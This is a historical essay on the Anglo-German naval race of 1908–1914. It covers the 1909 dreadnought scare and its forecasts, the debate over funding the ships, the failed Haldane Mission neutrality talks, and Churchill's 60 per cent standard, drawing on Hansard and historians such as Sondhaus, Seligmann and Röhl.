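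Other reports concerned guns and metal. Dawson passed on news of German purchases of nickel, which was used in armour and heavy guns. In June he reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. Argentine officers who had toured Essen told the Admiralty that about a hundred large guns were nearly ready. At twelve guns a ship, these would arm only eight or nine ships, and Germany openly had nine under construction.

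### What the Admiralty got right

At the end of March, Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that in the autumn of 1908 he had promised two contracts, one to Schichau for the battleship *Oldenburg* and one to Blohm und Voss for the battlecruiser *Goeben*. He said that he had wanted a better price, that the firms would get no money until the Reichstag voted it, and that he expected the ships 36 months after 1 April 1909. He added that if Schichau had started work early, it had done so to avoid dismissing its men.

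The Admiralty was right about the early contracts and collection of material. It was also right that one keel had been laid early, though only by about a month according to Sondhaus's dates. It was wrong about the number of ships, since McKenna told the Commons that work on guns and materials had begun for four. Its most serious mistake was assuming that a ship started early would be finished early. The *Oldenburg* took 38 months, longer than any of the German dreadnoughts begun before it.

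McKenna later maintained that Tirpitz had meant to speed up his programme but gave up the idea when the British noticed. Marder also thought that Tirpitz had tried to speed it up. Sondhaus rejects this because the building dates show no acceleration. The dates cannot prove what Tirpitz originally intended, but a contract allowing 36 months fits poorly with a plan to build a fleet in secret, and Dumas had reported a plain commercial motive before the scare began.

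### The forecasts for spring 1912

Parliament argued about how strong the British and German fleets would be in the spring of 1912, when the ships in the 1909–10 estimates were due to be ready. Both sides of the debate counted only dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, although the government said Britain would still have 40 pre-dreadnoughts less than twenty years old (Hansard, 29 March 1909). The table compares the forecasts with what Germany actually had.

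| Forecast for spring 1912 | German ships | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Asquith's "certainty" | 13 | Germany finishes every ship up to the 1909–10 programme |
| The Admiralty's calculation in January 1909, which ministers called a possibility in March | 17 | It also finishes the four ships of 1910–11 |
| The Admiralty's upper figure, which Balfour used in the Commons | 21 | It begins eight ships in 1909 and builds each in two years |
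| Balfour's most extreme case | 25 | It begins four more on 1 April 1910 |
| Actually finished by the end of March 1912 | 9, or 10 with the *Blücher* | |

Even the figure that Asquith, prime minister since April 1908, called a certainty was too high. McKenna expected Germany to finish the four ships of its 1908–09 programme in the autumn of 1910, but it finished them between July and September 1911. He expected the next four by August 1911, but they were ready between May and October 1912.

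Most of the gap between 13 and 9 comes from the time allowed for building. Germany was beginning about four ships a year, so every extra three months of building time meant one fewer ship finished by a given date. Balfour insisted on allowing two years for both countries. The German ships of 1908–09 took 33 months on average by Sondhaus's dates, nine months longer than Balfour allowed, which accounts for about three ships. The higher forecasts also assumed that Germany would keep starting ships early and in larger numbers, but it did not.

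Seligmann explains why German yards were slower than they looked. The German navy changed its designs during construction and inspected important parts late. One combine, Krupp-Dillinger, made almost all the armour plate and often delivered it late. British visitors admired the large modern workshops but could not see the delays. McKenna had cited armour as one of the signs of German strength, but its late delivery was actually delaying the ships.

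Asquith told the Commons that a year earlier he had believed Germany needed 30 months to build a dreadnought and Britain 24, but that he no longer did. He should have kept the old estimate, because Britain was still about half a year faster. The first four British ships of the 1909–10 programme took between 24 and 31 months. By abandoning that estimate, ministers lost the best argument for waiting to see what Germany built before responding.

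The Admiralty chose the worst reading of each report. Seligmann thinks this was probably prudence, since Tirpitz had been caught doing what he had always denied, and the British no longer trusted his assurances about delivery. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". A government can reasonably add such a margin when deciding how many ships it needs to be safe, but ministers mislead when they present the resulting figure as the number the rival will probably have.

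Sondhaus blames Tirpitz for letting the rumour of faster German shipbuilding continue until he had seen the British estimates. Berlin had assured London that it did not intend to accelerate, but Tirpitz gave the Reichstag's budget committee a figure only on 17 March, the day after the Commons debate began. He said that Germany would have 13 ships late in 1912, which proved about right. A week earlier Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had proposed that each country's attachés inspect the other's ships under construction. Germany refused because Tirpitz wanted to keep his latest designs secret.

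### Four ships, six or eight

McKenna had been a Treasury minister and a strict opponent of defence spending, and Asquith had sent him to the Admiralty largely for that reason. Yet in the spring of 1908 McKenna and Fisher wanted at least four battleships in the next programme and preferably six. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, the President of the Board of Trade, wanted no more than four.

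In December 1908 McKenna asked the cabinet for six dreadnoughts. On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords signed a statement that Germany was accelerating its shipbuilding, and they let ministers know they would resign together if the government ignored it. The Admiralty then raised its demand to eight. Lloyd George dismissed the intelligence as "contractors' gossip" and warned Asquith in February that such heavy spending would drive the radical Liberals into "open sedition".

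On 24 February the cabinet agreed to order four ships at once and to take powers to order four more, to be laid down by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. This let both sides claim to have won, and it let the Admiralty order turrets, guns and armour for the additional ships months before laying their keels.

McKenna presented estimates of £35.1 million on 16 March, an increase of £2.8 million. Balfour, for the opposition, said that Britain was in danger of losing even a one-power standard in the new ships. George Wyndham, a Conservative member, supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The Spectator (1909) objected that the four conditional ships made the government's intentions too vague. On 17 March 36 Liberals voted with Labour against the increase and lost by 322 to 83. Lloyd George and Churchill then offered to support a firm commitment to six ships, but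 by then this was too few for those who wanted eight.

McKenna announced in July that the government would build the second four dreadnoughts. In March ministers had tied these ships to accelerated German shipbuilding, but Hansard shows that he now gave great weight to Italy and Austria-Hungary, each of which had adopted a four-dreadnought programme. He also pointed out that Germany had laid down eleven large ships in three years and Britain eight. The Commons approved by 280 to 98. Australia and New Zealand each paid for a battlecruiser, which brought the total to ten.

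The four conditional ships were not ready in time for the danger they were meant to meet. By Sondhaus's dates, Britain had 15 of the new ships at the end of March 1912 instead of the planned 20, and none of the 15 was a conditional ship. The first of the four, the *Monarch*, followed in April. Britain would have led Germany by 15 to 9 that spring even if it had not ordered them. They only added to Britain's lead later, when it was already growing.

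### Arms firms and newspapers

Many people came to believe that the arms trade had invented the whole affair. *The Naval Scare of 1909* (Papers Past, 1912) reprints an article in which the London weekly *The Economist* blamed the scare on false information, imaginative journalism and firms that needed orders. The article recalled McKenna's admission in February 1911 that none of the German ships of 1909–10 would be ready that year. Hirst's *The Six Panics, and Other Essays* (1913) described such alarms as a hoax played repeatedly on Britain's leaders.

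Accounts of the scare have usually blamed Herbert Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which had an expensive new gun plant and too few orders. He had been warning the government about Krupp since May 1906. The cabinet agreed on its four-plus-four plan a week before he visited Downing Street on 3 March 1909, although Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by peace campaigners, says the visit had a profound effect on policy. The Admiralty had also known about Krupp's growth before Mulliner first wrote, and the Controller of the Navy responded to his 1906 letter by asking for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

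Mulliner's firm gained little at first. Coventry was one of only three British companies that could make turrets for battleships, according to Hansard for 26 July 1909, but Hansard for 14 July shows that it had received a trial order for guns and no order for heavy turrets. *Arming All Sides* suggests that the government could not be seen to reward a firm that had lobbied so openly. Mulliner resigned with a generous payment, and the large orders came after Reginald Bacon, the *Dreadnought*'s first captain, replaced him. The Admiralty had meanwhile approached the other two firms itself. According to Hansard for 5 April, it first asked one of them in November 1908 about increasing its output, and both began extending their works in February 1909.

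Some historians kept a milder version of the older view. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on suspicion and assumption, and Nicholas Lambert has argued that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to get money. Seligmann's best evidence against them comes from papers not meant to persuade the public. In January 1909 the Fourth Sea Lord, Sir Alfred Winsloe, explained the German acceleration to a fellow officer in a private letter and plainly believed in it. Four years later an internal Admiralty handbook still stated as fact that Germany had allotted the two contracts early. McKenna also risked his career by changing sides, and he is unlikely to have done that for a story he thought was false.

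Seligmann argues convincingly that the Admiralty was sincere, but less convincingly that its sources were independent. He treats Dawson as corroboration for Heath. Dawson was a senior man at Vickers, which could expect to gain as much from a large programme as Coventry could, and the Admiralty seems to have trusted him because he had once been a naval officer. Tirpitz's admission confirmed what Dawson saw at Danzig. Dawson's reports on nickel were more open to interpretation, and they suggested an expansion that never came.

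Newspapers probably influenced the number of ships more than they influenced the belief that Germany was speeding up its shipbuilding, which began in confidential reports. The Conservative press had wanted seven capital ships a year as early as February 1908. The Navy League, a pressure group, was calling for eight that autumn, after the *Daily Telegraph* had printed an interview in which the Kaiser said that most of his subjects were hostile to Britain. By March 1909 a firm promise of six could no longer settle the matter. While some papers simply repeated the Admiralty's case, the *Spectator* found the government's forecasts confused and reminded Fisher that sixteen months earlier he had told the country to sleep quietly in its beds.

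### Paying for the ships

Lloyd George had to pay for the navy and for social reforms in the same year. His budget of 29 April 1909, which became known as the People's Budget, put an extra tax on incomes above £5,000, raised other income tax rates, doubled the rates of inheritance tax and introduced four taxes on land. The richest tenth of the population would pay three-quarters of the increase. Unionists who had demanded eight ships fought the taxes. Arthur Lee replied to the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that the budget contained no money for the four conditional ships, which would be paid for later.

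In November the House of Lords rejected the budget by 350 to 75, the first money bill it had thrown out in almost fifty years. The Liberals lost their majority in the election that followed and had to rely on Irish members to pass the budget in April 1910. By then McKenna had asked for £40.6 million for the next year's navy, a sum he called gigantic (Hansard, 14 March 1910).

Germany found it harder to raise the money. Its naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909 (Seligmann and Epkenhans, *Tirpitz Triumphant?*, 2024). Bülow tried to introduce an inheritance tax, which the landed nobility opposed. In June 1909 the Conservatives deserted his coalition and voted down his tax reform, and he lost office. British landowners also resisted new taxes, but Asquith's government eventually got its money.

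### Doubts in Berlin

Bülow had begun to question the naval programme before the British ordered their eight ships. Germany had been largely isolated since Britain's agreement with Russia in 1907, and Bülow thought that it would soon have to spend more on its army and could not afford a strong navy as well. He asked Tirpitz whether the German people could face a British attack without fear. Tirpitz had to admit that the fleet had no real chance against the Royal Navy, which meant that Germany was still in the danger period of the risk theory eleven years after the first Navy Law.

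At Christmas 1908 Bülow suggested beginning three capital ships a year until 1914 instead of four until 1911. Germany would have built the same number of ships, but some of them later. Tirpitz, who was counting on another Novelle in 1912, called the idea a humiliation. He suspected that big-navy supporters in London were arranging the scare.

Bülow also asked whether Germany needed so many battleships. Vice Admiral Carl Galster had published pamphlets in favour of other weapons, and Bülow wanted to discuss mines, submarines and coastal guns. Count Baudissin, the head of the Admiralty Staff, had apparently advised him. Tirpitz treated this as heresy and persuaded the Kaiser to support him. Bülow could not press the point because he had lost much of his standing by failing to stop the *Daily Telegraph* interview. A meeting of ministers and admirals in early June 1909 ended without agreement.

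The British response nevertheless changed Tirpitz's expectations. In May 1909, before the second four ships were certain, he told the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for better relations with Britain. He now spoke of improving training and readiness instead of building more ships. By the spring of 1911 Britain had 27 new capital ships built or under construction, including the two from Australia and New Zealand, while Germany had 17. Sondhaus concludes that the British had overestimated Germany and built more ships than they needed, and that the extra ships left Germany unable to win the race.

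Bülow resigned in July 1909. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered Britain talks the following month, but Tirpitz stayed in office with the Kaiser's support, and the Navy Law remained in force.

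## The talks on naval limits and the Haldane Mission, 1908–1912

Bethmann offered talks in August 1909, a year after the Kaiser had refused to discuss the fleet with the British at all. In August 1908 King Edward VII visited the Kaiser at Kronberg, near Frankfurt, with Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official of the Foreign Office. Hardinge told the Kaiser that relations could not improve while Germany kept building warships at its present rate. The Kaiser answered that he would rather go to war than let a foreign government dictate to him about his navy.

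### Ships first or promises first

Bethmann was more accommodating. He offered to start fewer capital ships in the next few years and make up the number later. In return he wanted a political agreement in which each country promised to stay neutral if a third power attacked the other. Grey wanted fewer German ships before any political agreement, or at least together with one. He also objected that a promise of neutrality would give Germany more than Britain had given France or Russia, with whom it had only settled particular disputes.

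Each government had good reason to want the other to concede first. Germany did not want to weaken its fleet until it knew that Britain would stay out of a war against Germany, and Britain did not want to give that assurance while Germany was still building ships to use against it. Slowing German shipbuilding would also have done little for Britain, since moving a ship from 1910 to 1913 would have delayed the expense without reducing the final size of the German fleet.

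In July 1910 Asquith told the Commons that the German government had explained it could not build fewer ships unless the Reichstag repealed the Navy Law, and that German opinion would not support repeal (speech quoted in Asquith's *The Genesis of the War*, 1923). Tirpitz had designed the law to bind the Reichstag, and it now gave his government a respectable reason for refusing the British. But the law was not as rigid as this implied, since the Reichstag had already amended it twice to enlarge the programme.

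A more modest proposal, to exchange information about ships under construction, had better prospects. The two governments were still discussing it, along with a political agreement, when the Agadir crisis interrupted the talks in July 1911.

### Agadir and the message to Berlin

In the spring of 1911 France sent troops to Fez, in the interior of Morocco. Germany thought this went beyond what the powers had accepted at Algeciras in 1906, and in July it sent the gunboat *Panther* to the port of Agadir to press for compensation. Lloyd George, who had led the resistance to naval spending in 1909, warned in a speech on 21 July that Britain would not let others ignore its interests. In November Germany accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for part of the French Congo. Many Germans thought the settlement was a humiliation.

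The Agadir crisis gave both governments a reason to talk and made the naval question more urgent. Germany's building rate was due to fall to two ships a year in 1912, and public anger at Britain gave Tirpitz an opportunity to ask for another Novelle. Bethmann opposed a large increase because he wanted better relations with Britain and because Germany also needed money for its army, which might have to fight France and Russia together. Churchill became First Lord of the Admiralty in October 1911. He had opposed the naval increases of 1909, but the crisis left him determined to prepare the fleet for war.

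Two businessmen opened the way for new talks. Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg-America shipping line, knew the Kaiser well, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born financier in London, had been a close friend of Edward VII. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl, 2014) credits them with the initiative, but Churchill wrote that he and Lloyd George had proposed an approach, consulted Grey and asked Cassel to go to Berlin. Haldane at first believed that the Kaiser had made the first move. These accounts may all be partly true, since Ballin and Cassel had good reason to tell each government that the other was eager.

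Churchill also admitted to a second motive, though this does not make the approach insincere. If Britain tried to reach an agreement with Germany and failed, he and Lloyd George would find it easier to get money for the navy from the cabinet and the Commons.

Cassel took a short memorandum to Berlin on 29 January 1912. It had three points:

- Germany was to accept British naval superiority as essential. It was not to enlarge its present naval programme and was to slow or reduce it if possible.
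- Britain would not obstruct German colonial expansion, and would discuss where it could help.
- The two countries would consider promising not to join in aggressive plans against each other.

Cassel reported that the Kaiser was "enchanted, almost childishly so". According to Röhl, the Kaiser thought that fear of his fleet had brought the British round. Tirpitz suspected that the British wanted to wreck his programme, and the first point of the memorandum gave him grounds to think so.

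Cassel also brought back Bethmann's summary of the coming Novelle. Churchill studied it overnight and wrote to Grey on 31 January that "the spirit may be good, but the facts are grim". Germany would begin three ships one year and two the next, instead of two every year, and would keep a third squadron of battleships fully manned. Churchill calculated that the British response would cost at least £3 million a year. He saw one chance of agreement. Germany could keep its law but take twelve years to build the ships planned for the next six. This would have roughly halved the German rate of building without requiring Tirpitz to give up any ships.

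### Why the cabinet sent Haldane

On 3 February Cassel sent Ballin a telegram that, according to the Churchill Archives Centre catalogue, he had drafted with Churchill, Grey and Haldane, the Secretary of State for War. It welcomed the German reply but warned that the new programme would force Britain to increase its spending immediately, which would make negotiations difficult or impossible. If Germany could change the programme's tempo or otherwise avoid this, the telegram said, Britain was ready to talk, and a minister could visit Berlin privately and unofficially.

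Richard Haldane was a natural choice. He spoke German, had met the Kaiser in Berlin in 1906, and had negotiated with him at Windsor in 1907 about the Baghdad Railway, a German-backed line through the Turkish empire towards the Persian Gulf. He could also claim to be travelling on university business. Sending him instead of Grey allowed the cabinet to explore an agreement without committing itself. The Kaiser later wrote that Churchill and Grey had quarrelled over who should have the glory of going, but Churchill denied that anyone had considered sending him.

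Haldane knew much more about armies than about navies. On 5 February, three days before his first meeting, he wrote to Churchill to ask how many more ships and how much money Britain would need if the Novelle passed. According to the catalogue of Cambridge University Libraries, he also asked whether Britain could reasonably object to the new German squadron. The Admiralty soon regarded that squadron as one of the most dangerous parts of the plan.

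### Three conversations in Berlin

On 8 February Haldane talked with Bethmann at the British embassy for more than an hour and a half. He argued that Germany's army, fleet and alliances were naturally driving other powers together. He said that Britain had no secret military treaties, but that Germany must not count on British neutrality if it attacked France. He also said that if Germany added ships, Britain would lay down two keels for each one. He was less troubled by the third squadron, which he thought Britain could match by moving ships to northern waters without building more.

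Haldane's statement about secret treaties was accurate. But British and French officers had been planning together since early 1906 for a possible German invasion of France, with Campbell-Bannerman's approval, as Asquith confirmed after the war. When Bethmann mentioned the British military preparations of autumn 1911, Haldane said they were a departmental matter, needed to bring the small British army closer to German standards of readiness. Bethmann could reasonably have suspected that Haldane was leaving something out.

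The next day Haldane had lunch with the Kaiser and then spent nearly three hours with him and Tirpitz. Tirpitz defended the Novelle and wanted Britain to limit its building too. He complained that the two-power standard was hard on Germany. Haldane replied that an agreement would be "bones without flesh" if Germany began it by building more ships. Since they could not agree on a ratio between the fleets, they considered leaving ships out of the agreement. Once the two governments had signed a political agreement, the Kaiser would announce that it had changed his plans and that he would spread the new ships over a longer period. Germany would start the three extra battleships in 1913, 1916 and 1919 instead of 1912, 1914 and 1916.

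The table compares the number of capital ships each country would have begun. The British figures are from Churchill's letter of 31 January.

| | 1912 | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, existing law | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Germany, draft Novelle | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Germany, with the delay discussed in Berlin | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
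| Britain, reply to the existing law | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| Britain, reply to the draft Novelle | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 27 |

Both sides talked about a slower tempo, but they meant very different things by it. Under the delay, Germany would have begun only one ship fewer in six years than the draft provided for, and would have begun that ship in 1919. At two keels to one, Britain would have needed 25 ships instead of 27. Churchill's own idea would have left Germany with six or eight new ships over the same period.

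The Kaiser gave Haldane a confidential copy of the draft Novelle. Haldane saw that it was long and complicated, put it in his pocket without reading it, and said he would leave it to the Admiralty. That evening he told Jules Cambon, the French ambassador in Berlin, that he wanted only to reduce tension and that Britain would stay loyal to the Entente.

Haldane last met Bethmann on 10 February. Bethmann seemed to agree with him about the ships but said that the opposition he faced was almost impossible to overcome, and that he could slow the programme only in exchange for a promise of British neutrality. Haldane could not accept Bethmann's draft agreement, and they rewrote parts of it together. They made better progress on the Baghdad Railway and on exchanges of territory in Africa. Both men said they were not there to strike a bargain.

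### The "luxury" speech

On 7 February, Churchill read that the Kaiser had opened the Reichstag with a promise of army and navy bills. He answered in a speech in Glasgow on 9 February, while Haldane was in Berlin. He said Britain's navy was a necessity, whereas Germany's was "more in the nature of a luxury", because Germany had been a great power before it had any ships. He promised that if others built more, Britain would increase its margin of superiority.

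German newspapers seized on Churchill's description of the German navy as a "luxury", a word that suggested extravagance in translation. Much of the Liberal press in Britain was also angry. Asquith thought Churchill had stated an obvious truth but chosen an unfortunate word. Haldane told the cabinet on his return that the speech had helped him, because he had been making the same argument.

Churchill later said that Haldane had read passages from his Glasgow speech aloud to the Kaiser and Tirpitz. This is doubtful, because Haldane's account describes only one long conversation with the two men, on the same day as the speech. The timing also means that the speech can hardly explain why Tirpitz conceded so little that afternoon. But it may have made later concessions harder for the Kaiser, who thought Churchill owed him an apology.

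### What the Admiralty found in the Novelle

Haldane was back in London on 12 February and handed the draft Novelle to Churchill, who sent the cabinet a translation two days later, according to the Churchill Archives Centre catalogue. The three new battleships were no surprise, but the number of men, submarines and torpedo boats alarmed the Admiralty. Asquith writes that the Novelle added 15,000 men and would keep about four-fifths of the German navy ready for immediate war, including 25 battleships and eight battlecruisers.

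These crews mattered because the German navy relied on conscripts, and for six months every winter its two active squadrons were full of new recruits. The British could relax a little during that time. A third active squadron, formed mostly from existing reserve ships, would remove this seasonal weakness. Churchill reckoned that if Germany could choose when to attack with 25 battleships, Britain would need 40 available within 24 hours.

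Much of the increase would therefore take effect before Germany had finished any new battleships. In Berlin, Haldane had mainly discussed when Germany should start three ships, and changing those dates would not have affected the crews. He had also told Bethmann that Britain could easily deal with the third squadron. When the British began objecting to crews and small craft, the Germans had some reason to feel they were changing their terms.

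The cabinet was divided on 14 February about how to continue the talks. Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, and Lord Crewe, the India secretary, wanted to keep discussing colonies. Asquith and Lloyd George would do so only if Germany gave up its naval increase. Grey, now handling the talks in London, raised the Admiralty's objections with the German ambassador, Count Paul Metternich. The Germans disputed the Admiralty's figures, and Churchill offered to let experts from both countries check them.

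Churchill was also planning to bring battleships home from the Mediterranean, which would mean relying on the French fleet there. In early March the Kaiser telegraphed that he would treat the move as a cause of war and answer it by mobilising. Bethmann offered to resign, and the Kaiser backed down. On 12 March Metternich hinted that Germany might withdraw the Novelle if Britain accepted a suitable political formula. For a few days the negotiations focused on the wording of this promise.

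### The two neutrality formulas

British and German leaders later gave conflicting accounts of what Germany had asked for. The draft that Haldane printed in his memoirs required each country to observe "benevolent neutrality" if the other became involved in a war, however the war had begun. This meant staying out of the war while favouring the other country. In the version in Asquith's book, Britain would have to stay neutral only in a war in which Germany "cannot be said to be the aggressor".

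The most likely explanation is that Haldane printed Bethmann's original and Asquith printed the version that Bethmann and Haldane revised on 10 February. Asquith's text also includes a promise not to make an unprovoked attack, which Haldane said he had suggested.

*Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the Haldane Mission, argues that many historians have overlooked this change. It lists Sidney Fay, Paul Kennedy, Zara Steiner and Fritz Fischer among those who wrote that Bethmann never gave up his demand for absolute neutrality. Asquith made the same claim, although the text he printed contradicts it. He had good reason to remember the harsher demand, since he had told the British public during the war that Germany had made it. The aggressor condition also appears in a 1915 account of the talks in the Colonist, a New Zealand newspaper.

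On 14 March the British cabinet approved a formula of its own. Britain would "neither make nor join in any unprovoked attack upon Germany" and would declare that none of its existing agreements had that purpose. Germany would promise the same. Haldane and Harcourt wanted to include the word "neutrality", but Grey refused. The Germans replied that civilised states already owed each other this much. According to the Colonist, they finally asked Britain to observe benevolent neutrality if war was "forced upon Germany". Grey declined because he feared damaging Britain's friendships with other powers.

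The table shows what each text would have required of Britain.

| War | Original German draft | German draft with the aggressor condition | British formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks France without provocation | Stay neutral, unless an existing treaty required otherwise | Free to help France | Free to help France |
| France attacks Germany without provocation | Stay neutral | Stay neutral | Must not join the attack |
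| Austria and Russia fight over the Balkans, and Germany supports Austria | Stay neutral, even if France joins Russia | Stay neutral unless Germany counts as the aggressor | Free to choose, as long as it does not join an unprovoked attack |

Britain could not have accepted the original draft. Haldane told Bethmann that it would prevent Britain from helping France even if Germany tried to seize Calais and Boulogne, and that Britain needed those ports in friendly hands for its own safety. The draft allowed for existing treaties, so Britain could still have defended Belgium, but Britain had no treaty to defend France.

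The aggressor condition resolved the two sides' disagreement about the simplest cases. Britain could help France if Germany attacked it without provocation, but would stay out if France attacked Germany to recover Alsace and Lorraine, which France had lost in 1871.

The disagreement was now about a war that started in eastern Europe. If Austria attacked Serbia, Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia to support Austria, the Germans would say that Russia had forced the war on them, and the Russians would blame Austria. France, as Russia's ally, would be drawn in, and Germany might attack it first. The text did not say who would decide which country was the aggressor. To help France, a British government would have had to announce that Germany was the aggressor, and Germany would then have accused Britain of breaking its word.

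The Foreign Office added in 1915 that the exemption for existing agreements favoured Germany. Germany could honour its treaty of alliance with Austria, whereas Britain had only informal understandings with France and Russia, and the draft barred it from making new agreements that would prevent neutrality. This objection is strong against the original draft but weaker against the later one, which left Britain free whenever Germany was clearly the aggressor. The objection still applied to a war in the Balkans, where the blame would be disputed and a war between the great powers was quite likely to begin.

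### What each side offered

| Subject | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | Wanted no increase and, if possible, fewer; threatened two keels for each addition | Offered to delay three extra battleships; in March hinted at withdrawing the Novelle |
| Building tempo | Wanted a large reduction | Offered one fewer ship begun by the end of 1917 |
| Crews | Objected after reading the draft | Offered no reduction |
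| Colonies | Offered exchanges of territory, and not to compete for some land that might come up for sale | Wanted a large African empire, but had no settled list of demands |
| Political promise | Offered not to join an unprovoked attack | Wanted neutrality, later only if Germany was not the aggressor |

The German hint of 12 March was much more generous than the delay discussed in Berlin, but it depended on a promise that Grey had already decided not to give. Asquith wrote to Grey that nothing short of neutrality would satisfy Germany, which was making no firm offer even in return for that. Germany published the Novelle on 22 March, and the Reichstag passed it in May. It raised the planned number of battleships from 38 to 41 but set starting dates, 1913 and 1916, for only two of the three new ships. Part of the delay discussed with Haldane therefore survived, although Asquith writes that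 the Germans introduced the bill "as it stood". Neither government wanted the blame for ending the talks, which continued for some weeks without much purpose.

### Why the talks failed

Most of what we know about the private conversations comes from participants who later had to defend themselves. Haldane published his account in 1920, five years after newspapers had helped drive him from office by calling him pro-German, so he had reason to stress how firm he had been. The Kaiser and Bethmann were answering the charge that Germany had caused the war, and Asquith's book was partly a reply to the Kaiser's. But Haldane worked from notes he made after each meeting, and he said that Bethmann and Tirpitz remembered much the same words. The memoirs are fairly reliable about what people said, but much less reliable about their motives.

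Haldane's uncertain authority caused confusion. Asquith described him as an explorer with no power to conclude an agreement. Haldane said the same in Berlin, but the Kaiser later demanded that the British return to Haldane's "offer". The historian E. L. Woodward blamed the Germans for treating tentative remarks as firm promises. Wolfgang Mommsen thought Haldane was wrong not to comment on the delay Germany proposed, because his silence let the Kaiser and Tirpitz believe they had conceded enough.

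Haldane's account supports Mommsen. He told the Kaiser that the British public would not take an agreement seriously without a large change in the programme, but that he personally thought any agreement valuable. The idea of leaving ships out of the text also reversed the January memorandum, which had made the naval programme the first condition. The misunderstanding made the Germans angrier and wasted several weeks, but both sides had corrected it by mid-March and still could not agree.

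Tirpitz's influence is a better explanation. Haldane came home worried that Germany would insist on the Novelle, that Tirpitz might replace Bethmann as chancellor, and that nobody in Berlin was in steady control of policy. Bethmann later called introducing the bill a mistake but doubted that he could have dropped it without a clear political gain in return. The Kaiser had the power to overrule Tirpitz. Röhl describes him as having to mediate between Tirpitz and Bethmann, and he gave way when Bethmann threatened to resign. Tirpitz could prevent Germany from giving up its programme for nothing, but he might not have been able to stop the Kaiser from trading it for British neutrality.

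The British refused that exchange partly because of France. Niall Ferguson has argued that they were inflexible because they felt strong at sea, and that they wanted Germany to recognise their superiority but would not promise neutrality in return. This is partly true, since Churchill was confident that Britain could outbuild Germany whatever happened. But the Germans overstated Britain's commitment to France, since Grey, as his biographer T. G. Otte points out, would not give the French a firm guarantee either. He wanted to keep both countries unsure what Britain would do, so that Germany would hesitate to attack and France would not become reckless. Any neutrality clause would have made this policy harder to maintain.

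Mistrust was important in 1912, but verifying the number of ships was not the main difficulty, because Germany published its Navy Law and could not easily hide a battleship or 15,000 extra sailors. The British might have worried more about whether Germany would keep a bargain after Bethmann left office. The Germans had a similar problem, because Britain could promise neutrality and then decide in a crisis that Germany was the aggressor. Germany would have had to give up ships immediately in return for a promise it could test only when war came.

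The Kaiser claimed in his memoirs that the British had staged the whole mission to obstruct his fleet. Churchill's private letter of 31 January is evidence against this, since he told Grey, with no public to impress, that they should try to reach an agreement. But the letter also confirms that he mainly wanted a reduction in the German programme.

Röhl thinks the aims of the two governments were incompatible from the start. On 10 January, before Cassel had left for Berlin, Bethmann told the Kaiser that an agreement would bring Germany a great colonial empire and "drive a wedge into the Triple Entente", the group formed by Britain, France and Russia. This would make Germany the leading power on the Continent. By 7 February the Kaiser was imagining himself as leader of a United States of Europe. Bethmann may have exaggerated to win over a master who loved grand ideas. But after the war he described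 the same goal more soberly, writing that a real understanding would have meant that France and Russia could no longer count on British support. Britain wanted to keep the Entente and spend less on ships, while Germany wanted to use its ships to loosen the Entente. Röhl's account explains more than the others because it shows why even the moderates on both sides could not settle.

*Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* tests the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's claim that countries must settle their political differences before they can disarm. The thesis concludes that a naval agreement was impossible while Germany kept the risk theory and Britain insisted on naval supremacy. It also traces the hostility to economic rivalry, but that explanation is less convincing for these talks. The economic questions under discussion, the Baghdad Railway and the African colonies, were the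 ones on which Haldane and Bethmann made progress, and the two governments had nearly completed agreements on both by 1914.

### Whether any agreement was possible

To end the race, an agreement would have had to make Germany both give up the Novelle and slow its existing programme. By Churchill's figures, dropping the Novelle alone would have meant three fewer German battleships and six fewer British ones over six years. Germany would still have begun 12 capital ships in that time, and Britain 21. Bethmann never offered to go below the existing law in 1912, and the Kaiser and Tirpitz would almost certainly have refused.

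The exchange that Metternich hinted at on 12 March was more realistic. If the cabinet had accepted the aggressor condition, Bethmann might have persuaded the Kaiser to withdraw the bill, and Britain would have avoided spending an extra £3 million a year. Britain would still have been free to defend France against a plain German attack. The idea had some backing in London, where Haldane and Harcourt supported using the word "neutrality".

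But Britain could have afforded the ships, and it could not so easily have repaired its relations with France and Russia. A neutrality treaty might have convinced either country that Britain would desert it and led it to make its own terms with Germany. Signing one would have meant taking that risk to save the cost of six battleships, so Grey's refusal is not surprising. Bethmann could hardly have asked the Kaiser to abandon the bill in return for the British formula, which only ruled out something Britain denied ever intending.

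A small agreement was probably possible. Britain could have promised not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, Germany could have delayed its three battleships, and both could have settled their colonial disputes. Mommsen thought only such small steps could have built enough confidence for a larger bargain. But Germany would still have increased its crews, so the Admiralty would have had to pay for most of its response anyway.

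## The end of the race and the coming of war, 1912–1914

On 18 March 1912, while the talks that followed Haldane's visit were still going on, Churchill announced to the Commons a rule tying British warship orders to German ones. The rule did not need German consent, and it left Berlin to decide whether more ships were worth having on those terms.

### The 60 per cent standard

Churchill disclosed that the Admiralty had for some years aimed to have 60 per cent more dreadnoughts and battlecruisers than Germany (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). He said he would keep to that margin as long as Germany kept to its existing Navy Law, but Britain would lay down two capital ships for each one Germany added to the law.

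This replaced the two-power standard. Churchill thought the old rule had made sense when the next two navies belonged to France and Russia, which were about equal in strength and might have fought together. Now the danger came from one large navy under a single government, close to the British coast. Ministers had kept the old rule by counting the United States as one of the two powers, but Churchill thought it made little sense on that basis.

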